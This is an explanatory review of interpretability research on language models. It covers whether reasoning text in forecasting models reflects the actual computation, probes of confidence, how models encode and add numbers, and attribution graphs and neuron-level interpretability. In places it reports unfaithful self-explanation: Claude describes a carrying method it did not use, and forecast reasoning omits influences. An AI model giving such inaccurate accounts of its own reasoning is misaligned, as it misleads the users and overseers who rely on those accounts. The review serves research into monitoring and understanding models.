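The second experiment was more reassuring, at least about honesty. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a misleading article for each of 489 questions, and the researchers added it to the prompt. The forecasting model accepted the article and cited it in its reasoning on 81.2% of the questions, and mentioned but resisted it on 14.7%. It accepted the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%).

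When the false article influenced the model, the reasoning mentioned it about 97% of the time, far more often than most models in the hint tests acknowledged a planted hint. This may be because the prompt told the model that it could refer to the articles, which made citing them part of the task. The counting was also lenient, because a question counted as a mention if any one of three runs cited the article. Still, a reader of the reasoning would usually have seen which source the forecast relied on. The reader would have had to recognize that the source was false, since the model accepted almost any plausible article.

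### Answering without reasoning

To see how much the reasoning contributed, the researchers gave a larger version of the model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer at once. They compared these answers with the ones it gave after reasoning normally.

On 302 test questions, the answer the model gave when forced to respond without reasoning matched its most common reasoned answer 67% of the time. On two other sets of questions, they matched 64% and 56% of the time. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning, with a correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, or about six questions out of 302. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

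The researchers conclude that the forecast is largely fixed before the reasoning begins. The usual answer stayed the same on only 67% of the questions, but some of the changes were probably random. The 8B version often gave different answers to the same question even when it reasoned every time. At the most predictable setting tested, only 66% of its answers to a question matched its most common answer. The small gain in accuracy is better evidence that the reasoning did little.

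However, a match doesn't prove that the forecast was settled before the model wrote its reasons. A doctor who glances at a chart and one who studies it for an hour may reach the same diagnosis because the evidence points that way, but the second would have changed her mind if she had found something unexpected.

The type of question may also explain why reasoning helped so little. The 8B model was right 86–94% of the time when one of the articles contained the answer, and only 26–33% of the time when none did. When an article contains the answer, the model mostly has to find it, and reasoning can't supply the missing facts when none does. Reasoning may help more with forecasting a series of measurements, since it clearly improved some of the forecasts that Ahamed and colleagues tested.

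The finding is useful whichever interpretation is right. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect when the forced answers were concentrated on one candidate, and let the model skip its reasoning in those cases. This saved 30–47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

### Does the probe know better than the model?

The same researchers trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, then compared the probes with the model's stated probability. In the table, AUROC measures how well each method ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The two GLM models are general-purpose and have public weights.

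| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

All three probes were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. But for the Eternis model, the probe was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so its only advantage was calibration. When this model stated a confidence of 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time. Someone who knew this could read 93% as 70% without looking inside the model.

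The researchers tried a correction of this kind on mathematics problems, and it gave one model's stated confidence a lower ECE than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143). They didn't correct the stated confidence in their forecasting comparison, so that comparison doesn't show that the Eternis model's internal state holds more information about the outcome than its stated confidence does.

The evidence from GLM-4.5-Air is stronger because its probe also ranked answers better, and still did when the researchers left out runs whose reasoning already stated a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's ranking advantage was no longer statistically clear after a similar check.

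It also matters when a probe reads the activations. The Eternis probe in the table read them late in the reasoning, and *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that activations from that stage may contain information copied from the text the model has just written. A probe at the end of the prompt ranked answers about as well, with an AUROC of 0.76. But at that point the activations are the same for every run of a question, so the probe can only separate easy questions from hard ones, which is possible without any information about what the model will write.

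Finally, the researchers checked whether a probe's estimate moved with the forecast when they removed or added an article. The two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of 1,792 cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 removals that left the reasoning unchanged. The rate expected by chance is 50%. The researchers describe the probe as a lie detector because of these results.

That description is too strong. Lying means saying something one believes to be false, usually to mislead, and these experiments don't test for that. They show that the reasoning left out an influence on the forecast, which could happen because the model had no way of detecting that influence. The probe was trained to estimate whether answers are correct, and it has no output for whether an article mattered or whether anything is being concealed. It is also unclear what the probe adds in this test, because running the prompt with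 and without an article already shows that the stated probability has changed.

The people behind these experiments work for companies with an interest in the method, and Silico did the work largely autonomously, with human feedback and review. The results are still worth considering, but independent tests on other models would be stronger evidence.

### Other models and harder questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. Most of these researchers also work at Goodfire. They cut the models' reasoning short at different points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe, forcing the model to answer, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far.

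On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before Gemini could predict the final answer from the text. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked to explain the term "New World Order", the probe gave the final answer a probability of over 90% at the first step, and the model then went through all four options three times. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that it was working out the answer as it wrote.

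Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar division in five small models not specially trained to reason. Before the models began reasoning, probes could usually predict their yes-or-no answers with an AUROC above 0.9. But on logic puzzles, where reasoning helped the models most, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88.

They then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer. This often flipped the answer, and more reliably than random pushes of the same size did. Some models produced false claims that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. These flips are causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide, but the push continued while the model wrote its final answer and may have changed that answer directly. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the same method had a negligible effect.

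Other reasoning models were easier to push. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether two of them, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would use an external tool to answer a request. A probe could predict the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9. Pushing the activations flipped up to 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test. One request was to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Qwen normally wrote that it could not play music. After the push, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

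In *Why2Speak*, by contrast, a probe applied three-quarters of the way through the reasoning still predicted the decision no better than a prediction based on the text alone. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.976 at the very end.

Whether an answer is settled in advance seems to depend on whether the model can reach it without working through steps. News questions with the relevant articles in the prompt seem similar to the general-knowledge questions in this respect. For a heart-risk forecast, a model may need no reasoning if it recalls a typical risk for 60-year-old smokers, but it probably needs some if it applies a published formula step by step. None of these studies tested a medical forecast.

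A hospital that pays for access to a closed model can't use a probe to test whether the forecast was settled before the reasoning, because it can't see the model's activations. Even with a public model, it would need to train a new probe whenever it changed models and check that probe on its own patients. But it can still remove facts from a patient's record, or compare forecasts with and without reasoning if the provider allows reasoning to be turned off. If twenty runs without reasoning centre on 27%, and so do twenty runs with it, the paragraphs about smoking and blood pressure probably did little to produce the patient's number. If the runs without reasoning centre on 20% instead, the reasoning made a difference, and the hospital can next edit the part about her smoking and see whether the forecast changes.

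## How do language models represent and compute with numbers?

When a model reaches a forecast before it writes any reasons, it does the whole calculation in its activations. Researchers have worked out parts of such calculations in detail, but only for tasks much simpler than estimating heart risk. The simplest of these tasks is reading a single number, such as a blood pressure of 150.

### Numbers as clock hands

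A model begins by replacing each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. Researchers have found that the embeddings of numbers such as 36, 37 and 38 follow a pattern closer to a set of clocks running at different speeds than to points in order along a line.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the open model GPT-J on the whole numbers from 0 to 360 and examined its activations after the first layer. Part of the activations grew steadily with the number, while other parts rose and fell in waves. The clearest waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The researchers also included a wave that repeats every 100 numbers in their description, partly because we count in tens.

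A wave with period T works like a clock hand that makes one full turn every T numbers. The model can store the hand's position for a number a as two values, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). Here is where the four hands point for 37.

| Period | Turns made by 37 | Where the hand stops | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.5 | 0.5 of a turn | The number is odd |
| 5 | 7.4 | 0.4 of a turn | The last digit is 2 or 7 |
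| 10 | 3.7 | 0.7 of a turn | The last digit is 7 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 of a turn | The number is about 37 |

The slowest hand moves only 3.6 degrees between 37 and 38, so a little noise in the activations could make them hard to tell apart. Without noise, that hand would be enough for numbers below 100. Suppose it shows only that the number is between 33 and 41. The period-10 hand moves 36 degrees for each number, and if it points to 7, the number must be 37. Written digits work in much the same way, with one digit for the rough size and another for the exact value.

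In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that this pattern is consistent across eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, whose embeddings shared the same 63 strongest waves. They then built a probe to detect waves and tested it on numbers in ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In most layers of the six models tested, the probe identified the exact number more than 90% of the time, even though it had not been trained on those numbers.

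In a small Llama model, probes trained on tidy arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. This is a reason for caution about the many studies that use only tidy prompts. "Universal" may also be too strong a word. Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion weights, and some of the same researchers had already reported in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) that the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 did not follow the pattern.

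### Smooth lines and hidden comparisons

Other researchers' conclusions seem to contradict this one. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, could reconstruct numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95. But the embeddings' main directions of variation accounted for less than 40% of the total, and the results got worse for numbers with more decimal places and for mixtures of positive and negative numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the embeddings of successive whole numbers do not fall in order when reduced to their main directions.

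These results conflict less with the wave pattern than their titles suggest. On the period-2 clock, 37 and 38 point in opposite directions, so a wave code should not look like a smooth line. For whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 999, an R² of 0.95 also allows a typical error of about 65, which is too large to tell 37 from 38. However, the wave studies mostly used whole numbers short enough to be one token, so they don't resolve the concern about decimals and negative numbers, and laboratory results contain many decimals.

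There is also evidence for a simpler code alongside the waves. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) used probes to read a number's logarithm, which gives its rough size. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) used the same approach on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion weights answered correctly only 50–70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number. Yet probes on the same models' activations identified the larger number 93–99% of the time.

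Part of this gap arises because the probes were trained on many questions with answers, while the models had only one worked example in the prompt. When the researchers trained the models on the task too, the models averaged 92% accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 94% without that training, so the weakness is much smaller in a larger model. Still, a model can answer wrongly even when its activations contain the correct comparison. Yuchi and colleagues also found that their probes were much less accurate on realistic text. When the probes estimated a number's size from Mistral-7B's activations, the typical error was 2.3% on artificial prompts but 19% on scientific papers.

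### Testing what the model uses

Researchers use activation patching to test whether certain activations affect a model's answer. They run the model on one prompt, such as "36 + 59 =", and save its activations. They then run it on another, such as "12 + 59 =", but replace some of the activations with the saved ones. If the model now favours 95 over 71, the substituted activations carry information that it uses to produce the answer.

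Kantamneni and Tegmark made this test more demanding by replacing the saved activations with values calculated from their formula of four waves and a straight line. If the formula had missed something important, the model should have failed to recover the answer. The table shows how much each replacement raised the score that the model converts into the right answer's probability. The last column is for a general-purpose summary of the activations that doesn't assume waves.

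| Task | Saved activations | Waves and line | General-purpose summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

The formula captured most of what the model used for addition and subtraction. It did worse than the general-purpose summary for multiplication, so the model must also use something the formula leaves out there.

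### Three accounts of addition

Clock hands make addition easy because adding two numbers means adding their turns. For 36 + 59, the period-10 hand makes 3.6 turns and then 5.9 more, for a total of 9.5, so it stops halfway round, at 5. The period-100 hand makes 0.36 of a turn and then 0.59 more, so it stops at 0.95 of a turn. The sum therefore ends in 5 and is about 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in this way. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the codes for the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. The feed-forward steps of layers 14 to 18 produce the code for the sum, and later layers turn that code into a score for each possible answer. Patching supports each stage. The researchers could not isolate the crucial operation, though, which is how the model combines the two codes. They suspect that it uses an identity from trigonometry,

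cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b),

but they didn't find this calculation in the activations.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models do arithmetic by looking at individual neurons, the single values that a feed-forward step computes on the way to its output. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama-3-8B to do arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly favoured the right answer, 158, along with about thirty others. Other neurons favoured answers that fit other patterns, and the right answer scored highest because it fit the most patterns. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

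They could assign 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule. To check that the rules mattered, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The drop was only partial, as expected if several rules support every answer.

The researchers also tested why the model sometimes gets sums wrong. Slightly more rules applied to those problems than to the ones it got right, though the researchers had expected fewer. The rules' combined push toward the right answer was weaker.

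*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum. Features that respond to adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

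The researchers found these paths with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others. *Circuit Tracing* builds these graphs by replacing parts of the model with more interpretable components. The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it correctly justifies the answer, but the graph shows no sign that Claude used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

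This is a clear example of an unfaithful self-explanation because the researchers could compare it with at least part of the computation. A patient who asks a model how it reached 27% might likewise get a textbook method that the model didn't follow.

### Do the accounts conflict?

All three accounts agree that the model separately works out properties of the answer, such as its rough size and its last digit, and that the right answer is the number that has all of them. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, but it could also be responding to the period-10 wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that waves described the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons well enough to preserve about 75% of the accuracy those neurons contributed.

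Researchers disagree about whether one procedure organises these parts. In the rotation account, the model first builds a code for the sum and then reads the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues find many independent rules rather than this sequence, and they regard the waves as one part of a more complicated mechanism. Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Their tasks did differ, since the rotation account covers addition and the bag of heuristics covers all four operations. The table above suggests that rotation would work poorly for multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark also acknowledge that the code for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

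A test from July 2026 shows that models also use these rules outside prompts like "36 + 59 =". In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. They identified the most important neurons for each format separately and found a small set that was important in all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

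Naganna and colleagues conclude that a model uses the same circuit, or set of connected parts, for every format, and fails when the circuit is in the wrong state. The first claim is well supported. The second explains the errors less well than it seems to, because the researchers copied activations from layers where a probe can already read the answer, so they may simply have copied the right answer too. The test also doesn't show whether the model uses rotation or heuristics, since they sorted the neurons using categories that Nikankin and colleagues had devised.

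### Continuing a series

A forecast of wine sales requires more than adding two given numbers, because the model must first find out what to add. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, studied how a model does this with sequences such as

403, 405, 400, …, 411, 417, 409, …, 416, 436, 438, 433, …, 444, 450, ?

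No number occurs twice, so the model can't copy the answer. But from 436 onwards, the steps between numbers repeat the steps from the beginning (+2, −5 and so on). The last step, from 444 to 450, is +6. In the first half, the step after +6 (from 411 to 417) was −8, so the next number should be 450 − 8 = 442.

The researchers propose that Llama solves the task in three stages:

1. It works out each step and stores it at the position of the number that the step leads to.
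2. It finds the place where the latest step occurred before, and retrieves the step that followed.
3. It adds the retrieved step to the last number.

The second stage resembles induction, a well-known mechanism in which a model that has read "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when it reads "A" again. Here the model would be applying induction to steps that are not written in the prompt.

Probes gave some support for the first stage, since they could decode the step of −8 at the position of 409 from about the seventh of the model's 32 layers. The main evidence for the other stages comes from activation patching. The researchers ran the model on a sequence of 100s, in which every step is zero, and inserted the activations from the position of 409 in the original sequence. They also inserted the values that determine where the last position directs its attention. The model's probability for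 92, which is 100 − 8, rose sharply when they patched from around layer 14.

This result is informative because the task can be solved another way. Every number in the second half is 33 more than its counterpart in the first, so a model could find 409 and add 33. In the patched sequence, nearly all the other numbers were 100, so the model had no such offset to use, and the −8 must have come from the activations at the position of 409. The test doesn't show how the model finds that position by itself, since the researchers supplied the directions.

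In another test, Chowdhury and colleagues swapped the labels that attention uses to find 417 and 409. If these labels had fully determined which step the model retrieved, it would have added 6 and answered 456. The probability of 456 rose, but 442 remained more likely. They take this to mean that the model relies more on the steps themselves than on their positions. This is weak evidence, because the labels depend on both the steps and their positions.

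The study also overstates how well the model did. Over 10,000 sequences, its forecasts had an R² of 0.996 and an average error of 4.27. The R² is high mainly because the sequences lie anywhere between 0 and 999, while the step to be predicted is never larger than 9. Repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5, which is hardly worse than Llama's. The patching experiments used 100 sequences that the model had continued exactly right. So the three stages may well describe what happens when Llama predicts the next number correctly, which it evidently often fails to do.

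### Estimating a distribution

Real measurements rarely repeat their steps exactly. A forecaster then needs a distribution of likely values, and one old method for estimating it is kernel density estimation. The method places a smooth bump over each value observed so far and averages the bumps. For n values X₁, …, Xₙ, the estimated density at x is

p(x) = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − Xᵢ) / h)

where K is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and h is its width, called the bandwidth.

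Suppose a clinic admitted 2, 3 and 7 patients on three days. With a bandwidth of 1, the bumps over 2, 3 and 7 have heights of 0.242, 0.399 and almost 0 at x = 3, so the density there is 0.641 / 3 = 0.21. At x = 5, which is at least 2 away from every value, the density is only 0.04. With a bandwidth of 2, the bumps overlap more, and the densities at 3 and 5 become 0.13 and 0.10. Wide bumps suit small datasets, since three days are weak evidence that the clinic never admits five patients. The bumps should get narrower as data accumulate. A standard rule makes the bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/5), where n is the number of data points, so halving the bandwidth requires 32 times as much data.

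Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density Estimation with LLMs*, gave Llama-2 up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn at random from a distribution and calculated the probabilities it assigned to the next number. With few numbers, the model's predictive distribution was nearly flat. As the model received more, its predictive distribution approached the true one along a path similar to that of kernel density estimation. Gemma and Mistral behaved similarly.

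Llama-2 did not exactly match the standard method, which uses bell-shaped bumps whose width follows a preset schedule. When the true distribution was narrow, Llama-2 adapted to it faster. Liu, Boullé and colleagues therefore fitted a version with bumps of adjustable width and shape, and these two settings were enough to reproduce much of the model's behaviour.

Like the surrogate formula for GPT-4's heart-risk forecasts, this describes the model's output. It doesn't show that Llama-2 computes that output by placing bumps over data points and averaging them. The researchers speculate that the mechanism is a blurred form of induction, in which the model raises the probability of numbers it has already read and of numbers near them.

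Later studies of the models' internals haven't confirmed that idea. The probes can read the spread of Llama-2's forecasts before the first digit, so information about the distribution is present by then, but they don't show how the model computed it. Chowdhury and colleagues found something like induction, but for steps that repeat exactly, and in a different model. Activation patching could test the idea more directly. If the model averages one bump per data point, replacing the activations for the 7 with those for a 12 should move about a third of the probability from around 7 to around 12 and leave the rest unchanged.

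### From sums to forecasts

Most of the models in these studies have 13 billion weights or fewer, and most of the prompts contain only a few whole numbers. A patient's record contains many more numbers, some irrelevant to the forecast.

Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, studied how irrelevant numbers affect models' answers. They showed four models a few example questions with answers, then asked for a fact about a different place or person, such as a place's population or a person's year of birth. The models' answers shifted towards the numbers in the examples. The shift was larger with more examples and in smaller models. Using probes, the researchers found a similar shift in the activations. The models also seem to store related quantities in overlapping ways. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe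 trained to read when people started work predicted their year of birth better than a probe trained on years of birth. If models also store the numbers in medical records in overlapping ways, it will be hard to tell which number a set of activations represents.

A forecast also depends on facts that aren't in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers found a small example when they had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The prompt didn't include the journal's founding date, so the model had to supply it. It then added 36 to 1959 to get 1995, using the same feature as in 36 + 59. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

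A heart-risk forecast would combine remembered facts and arithmetic on a much larger scale. If a model adds up points for age, blood pressure and smoking, knowing how it adds could explain some of the steps, but not why it gives smoking five points. If it instead recalls that 60-year-old smokers with high blood pressure have a risk of about 27%, it may not add at all.

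## How much of a real forecast can present tools trace?

The attribution graph is the main tool for finding out whether a model, on a given prompt, adds up points for age and smoking or recalls a typical risk. Anthropic used one to find the two paths that Claude used to add 36 and 59. To draw such a graph, researchers need parts of the model that a person can name. For years, most researchers believed that single neurons were unsuitable.

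### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) describes a well-known example in the image-recognition model Inception v1, where one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. If a language model's neuron responded to smoking, French verbs and baseball, we would learn little from its activity about why the model estimated a patient's risk at 27%.

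The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose a model has only two neurons and represents three concepts by these pairs of values:

- smoking: (1, 0)
- diabetes: (−0.5, 0.87)
- old age: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, later layers multiply each neuron's value by the matching number in that concept's pair and add the results. If only diabetes is present, the sum is about 1 for diabetes and −0.5 for smoking, which is enough to distinguish them. But the first neuron is involved in all three concepts and means nothing by itself. The scheme also works only when few concepts are present at once, because with all three the values cancel to zero.

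Sparse features are an attempt to undo this mixing. Researchers train a second network to reproduce part of the language model's computation, using many more units than the model has neurons but only a few at a time. In simplified form, the training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features.

A larger λ leaves fewer features active on each token but makes the copy less accurate. Many of the resulting features respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas.

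### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* starts with a replacement model, in which sparse features take the place of the feed-forward steps. Each feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The replacement is a rough copy. For a smaller model with 18 layers, it picked the same next token as the original on about half the prompts, excluding the easiest ones, where the original was at least 80% confident. To improve the match on a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce and fix the attention scores at the values the original computed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

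Next, the researchers run the prompt, note which features are active and calculate how strongly each one influences the others:

link from A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model is given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A "Texas" feature has an activation of 2, and its link to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 1.5, so it adds 3 to the "Austin" feature's input. If a "capital" feature adds another 2 and a correction term adds −0.5, the total input is 4.5. If this is above the "Austin" feature's threshold, the feature becomes active and influences later parts of the model.

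About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers therefore prune the graph, keeping the parts that most influence the output. Their usual settings remove about 90% of the features and other nodes, and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, so a person groups features with similar meanings and labels the groups.

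The finished graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing features in the original model. For the Dallas prompt, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made Claude name other states' capitals, and replacing the "Texas" features with those for California made it answer "Sacramento". The way researchers apply these changes guarantees that some of the internal effects will match the graph, so the researchers rely most on changes in the model's output.

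### The limits in March 2025

When Anthropic published this work in March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The published examples were successes, and even those captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic wrote in a general summary that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

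The graphs also leave out how the model's attention is determined. One prompt in *Circuit Tracing* asked for the rest of an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. The graph showed how "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" led to "DAG", but "National" had almost no links to the answer. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affected which words the model attended to. An attribution graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. That would be a serious gap in a forecast from news articles, where we might most want to know why the model relied on one article rather than another.

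### Cheaper labels and automated researchers

A language model can now do much of the labour cheaply. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and sort the descriptions into named groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one, while a researcher could take an hour or two to do the same work. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. Strengthening that group raised the probability of the right answer, and suppressing the group lowered it.

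The questions suited the method because the researchers already knew which intermediate step to look for. When they applied it to arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism. A label such as "numbers" would not help explain how a model combined a blood pressure of 150 with an age of 60. Open-ended searching also produced little. Another model sifted 1,000 labelled graphs of Wikipedia sentences and passed ten to the researchers, who found two of them interesting.

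In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process. Their agent receives a circuit, forms a hypothesis about each component, writes code to test it and tries again if the test fails. The researchers used 84 small networks built to carry out known procedures, such as counting or sorting, so they could check the explanations. At best, the agent scored 83% at identifying a network's task and 79% at assigning components to one of five broad roles. Its written descriptions of the components did worse, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

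The agents usually proposed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. With GPT-5.4, the agent's code ran without error only 52% of the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study and may well have overcome this weakness. The larger limitation is that these circuits averaged two components, which the agent didn't have to find. On a more realistic circuit, which Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, the agent correctly explained eight of ten components.

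### The return to neurons

Tracing a model's computation may not require sparse features. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reported that a model's own neurons describe its computation as sparsely as learned features do. If so, researchers could trace the model itself and avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces.

The idea reached a much wider audience in October through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, who helped discover the evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. On the new account, the famous neuron in Inception v1 responded to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share. Other neurons respond to odd mixtures because the range of things they detect expanded over time. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain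 "iy".

In a recent essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative range of a neuron's activation. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, on its most generous measure. The new estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and which activations are considered weak enough to ignore. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

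In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a model that uses only some of its feed-forward units, called experts, on each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. An AI agent wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. This test was fairly easy, because the comparison was with random text, most of which would have had nothing to do with the neuron's subject.

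Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the Gospel of John and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and it promoted the word "John" for both. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact.

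Single neurons are evidently more readable than researchers thought, at least in open models, but it is less clear that this makes a forecast readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply by inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the number is what matters to someone trying to follow the computation. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

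Others doubt the wider claims. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. There is no agreed way to measure that percentage, but it could be very low even if individual neurons are readable, because knowing what each neuron represents doesn't explain what they do together.

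### Do circuits mean what they seem to?

Researchers usually accept a circuit if the model needs it for a task and the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model. Two studies from May 2026 show that a circuit can pass such tests and still explain little.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five models with up to 4 billion weights for six tasks, including addition and school science questions. They did this once with large components (attention units and whole feed-forward steps) and once with single neurons. For large components, typically 89% of the circuit for one example belonged to the circuit for the task as a whole. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. This suggests that the circuits consist largely of components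 the model needs for many tasks, so identifying them does little to explain how it reaches a particular answer.

Neurons had the opposite problem. Their circuits were specific to a task, since removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's. But only about 4% of the neurons in the circuit for one example belonged to the circuit for the task. A list of the neurons behind our patient's forecast might therefore hardly apply to the next patient.

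The results also depended on the method. Li and Subramani used two common techniques for finding circuits and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. For large components, the circuits that the two techniques found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. One of the techniques, applied to two different tasks, found circuits with an overlap of 0.56, so changing the technique made more difference than changing the task.

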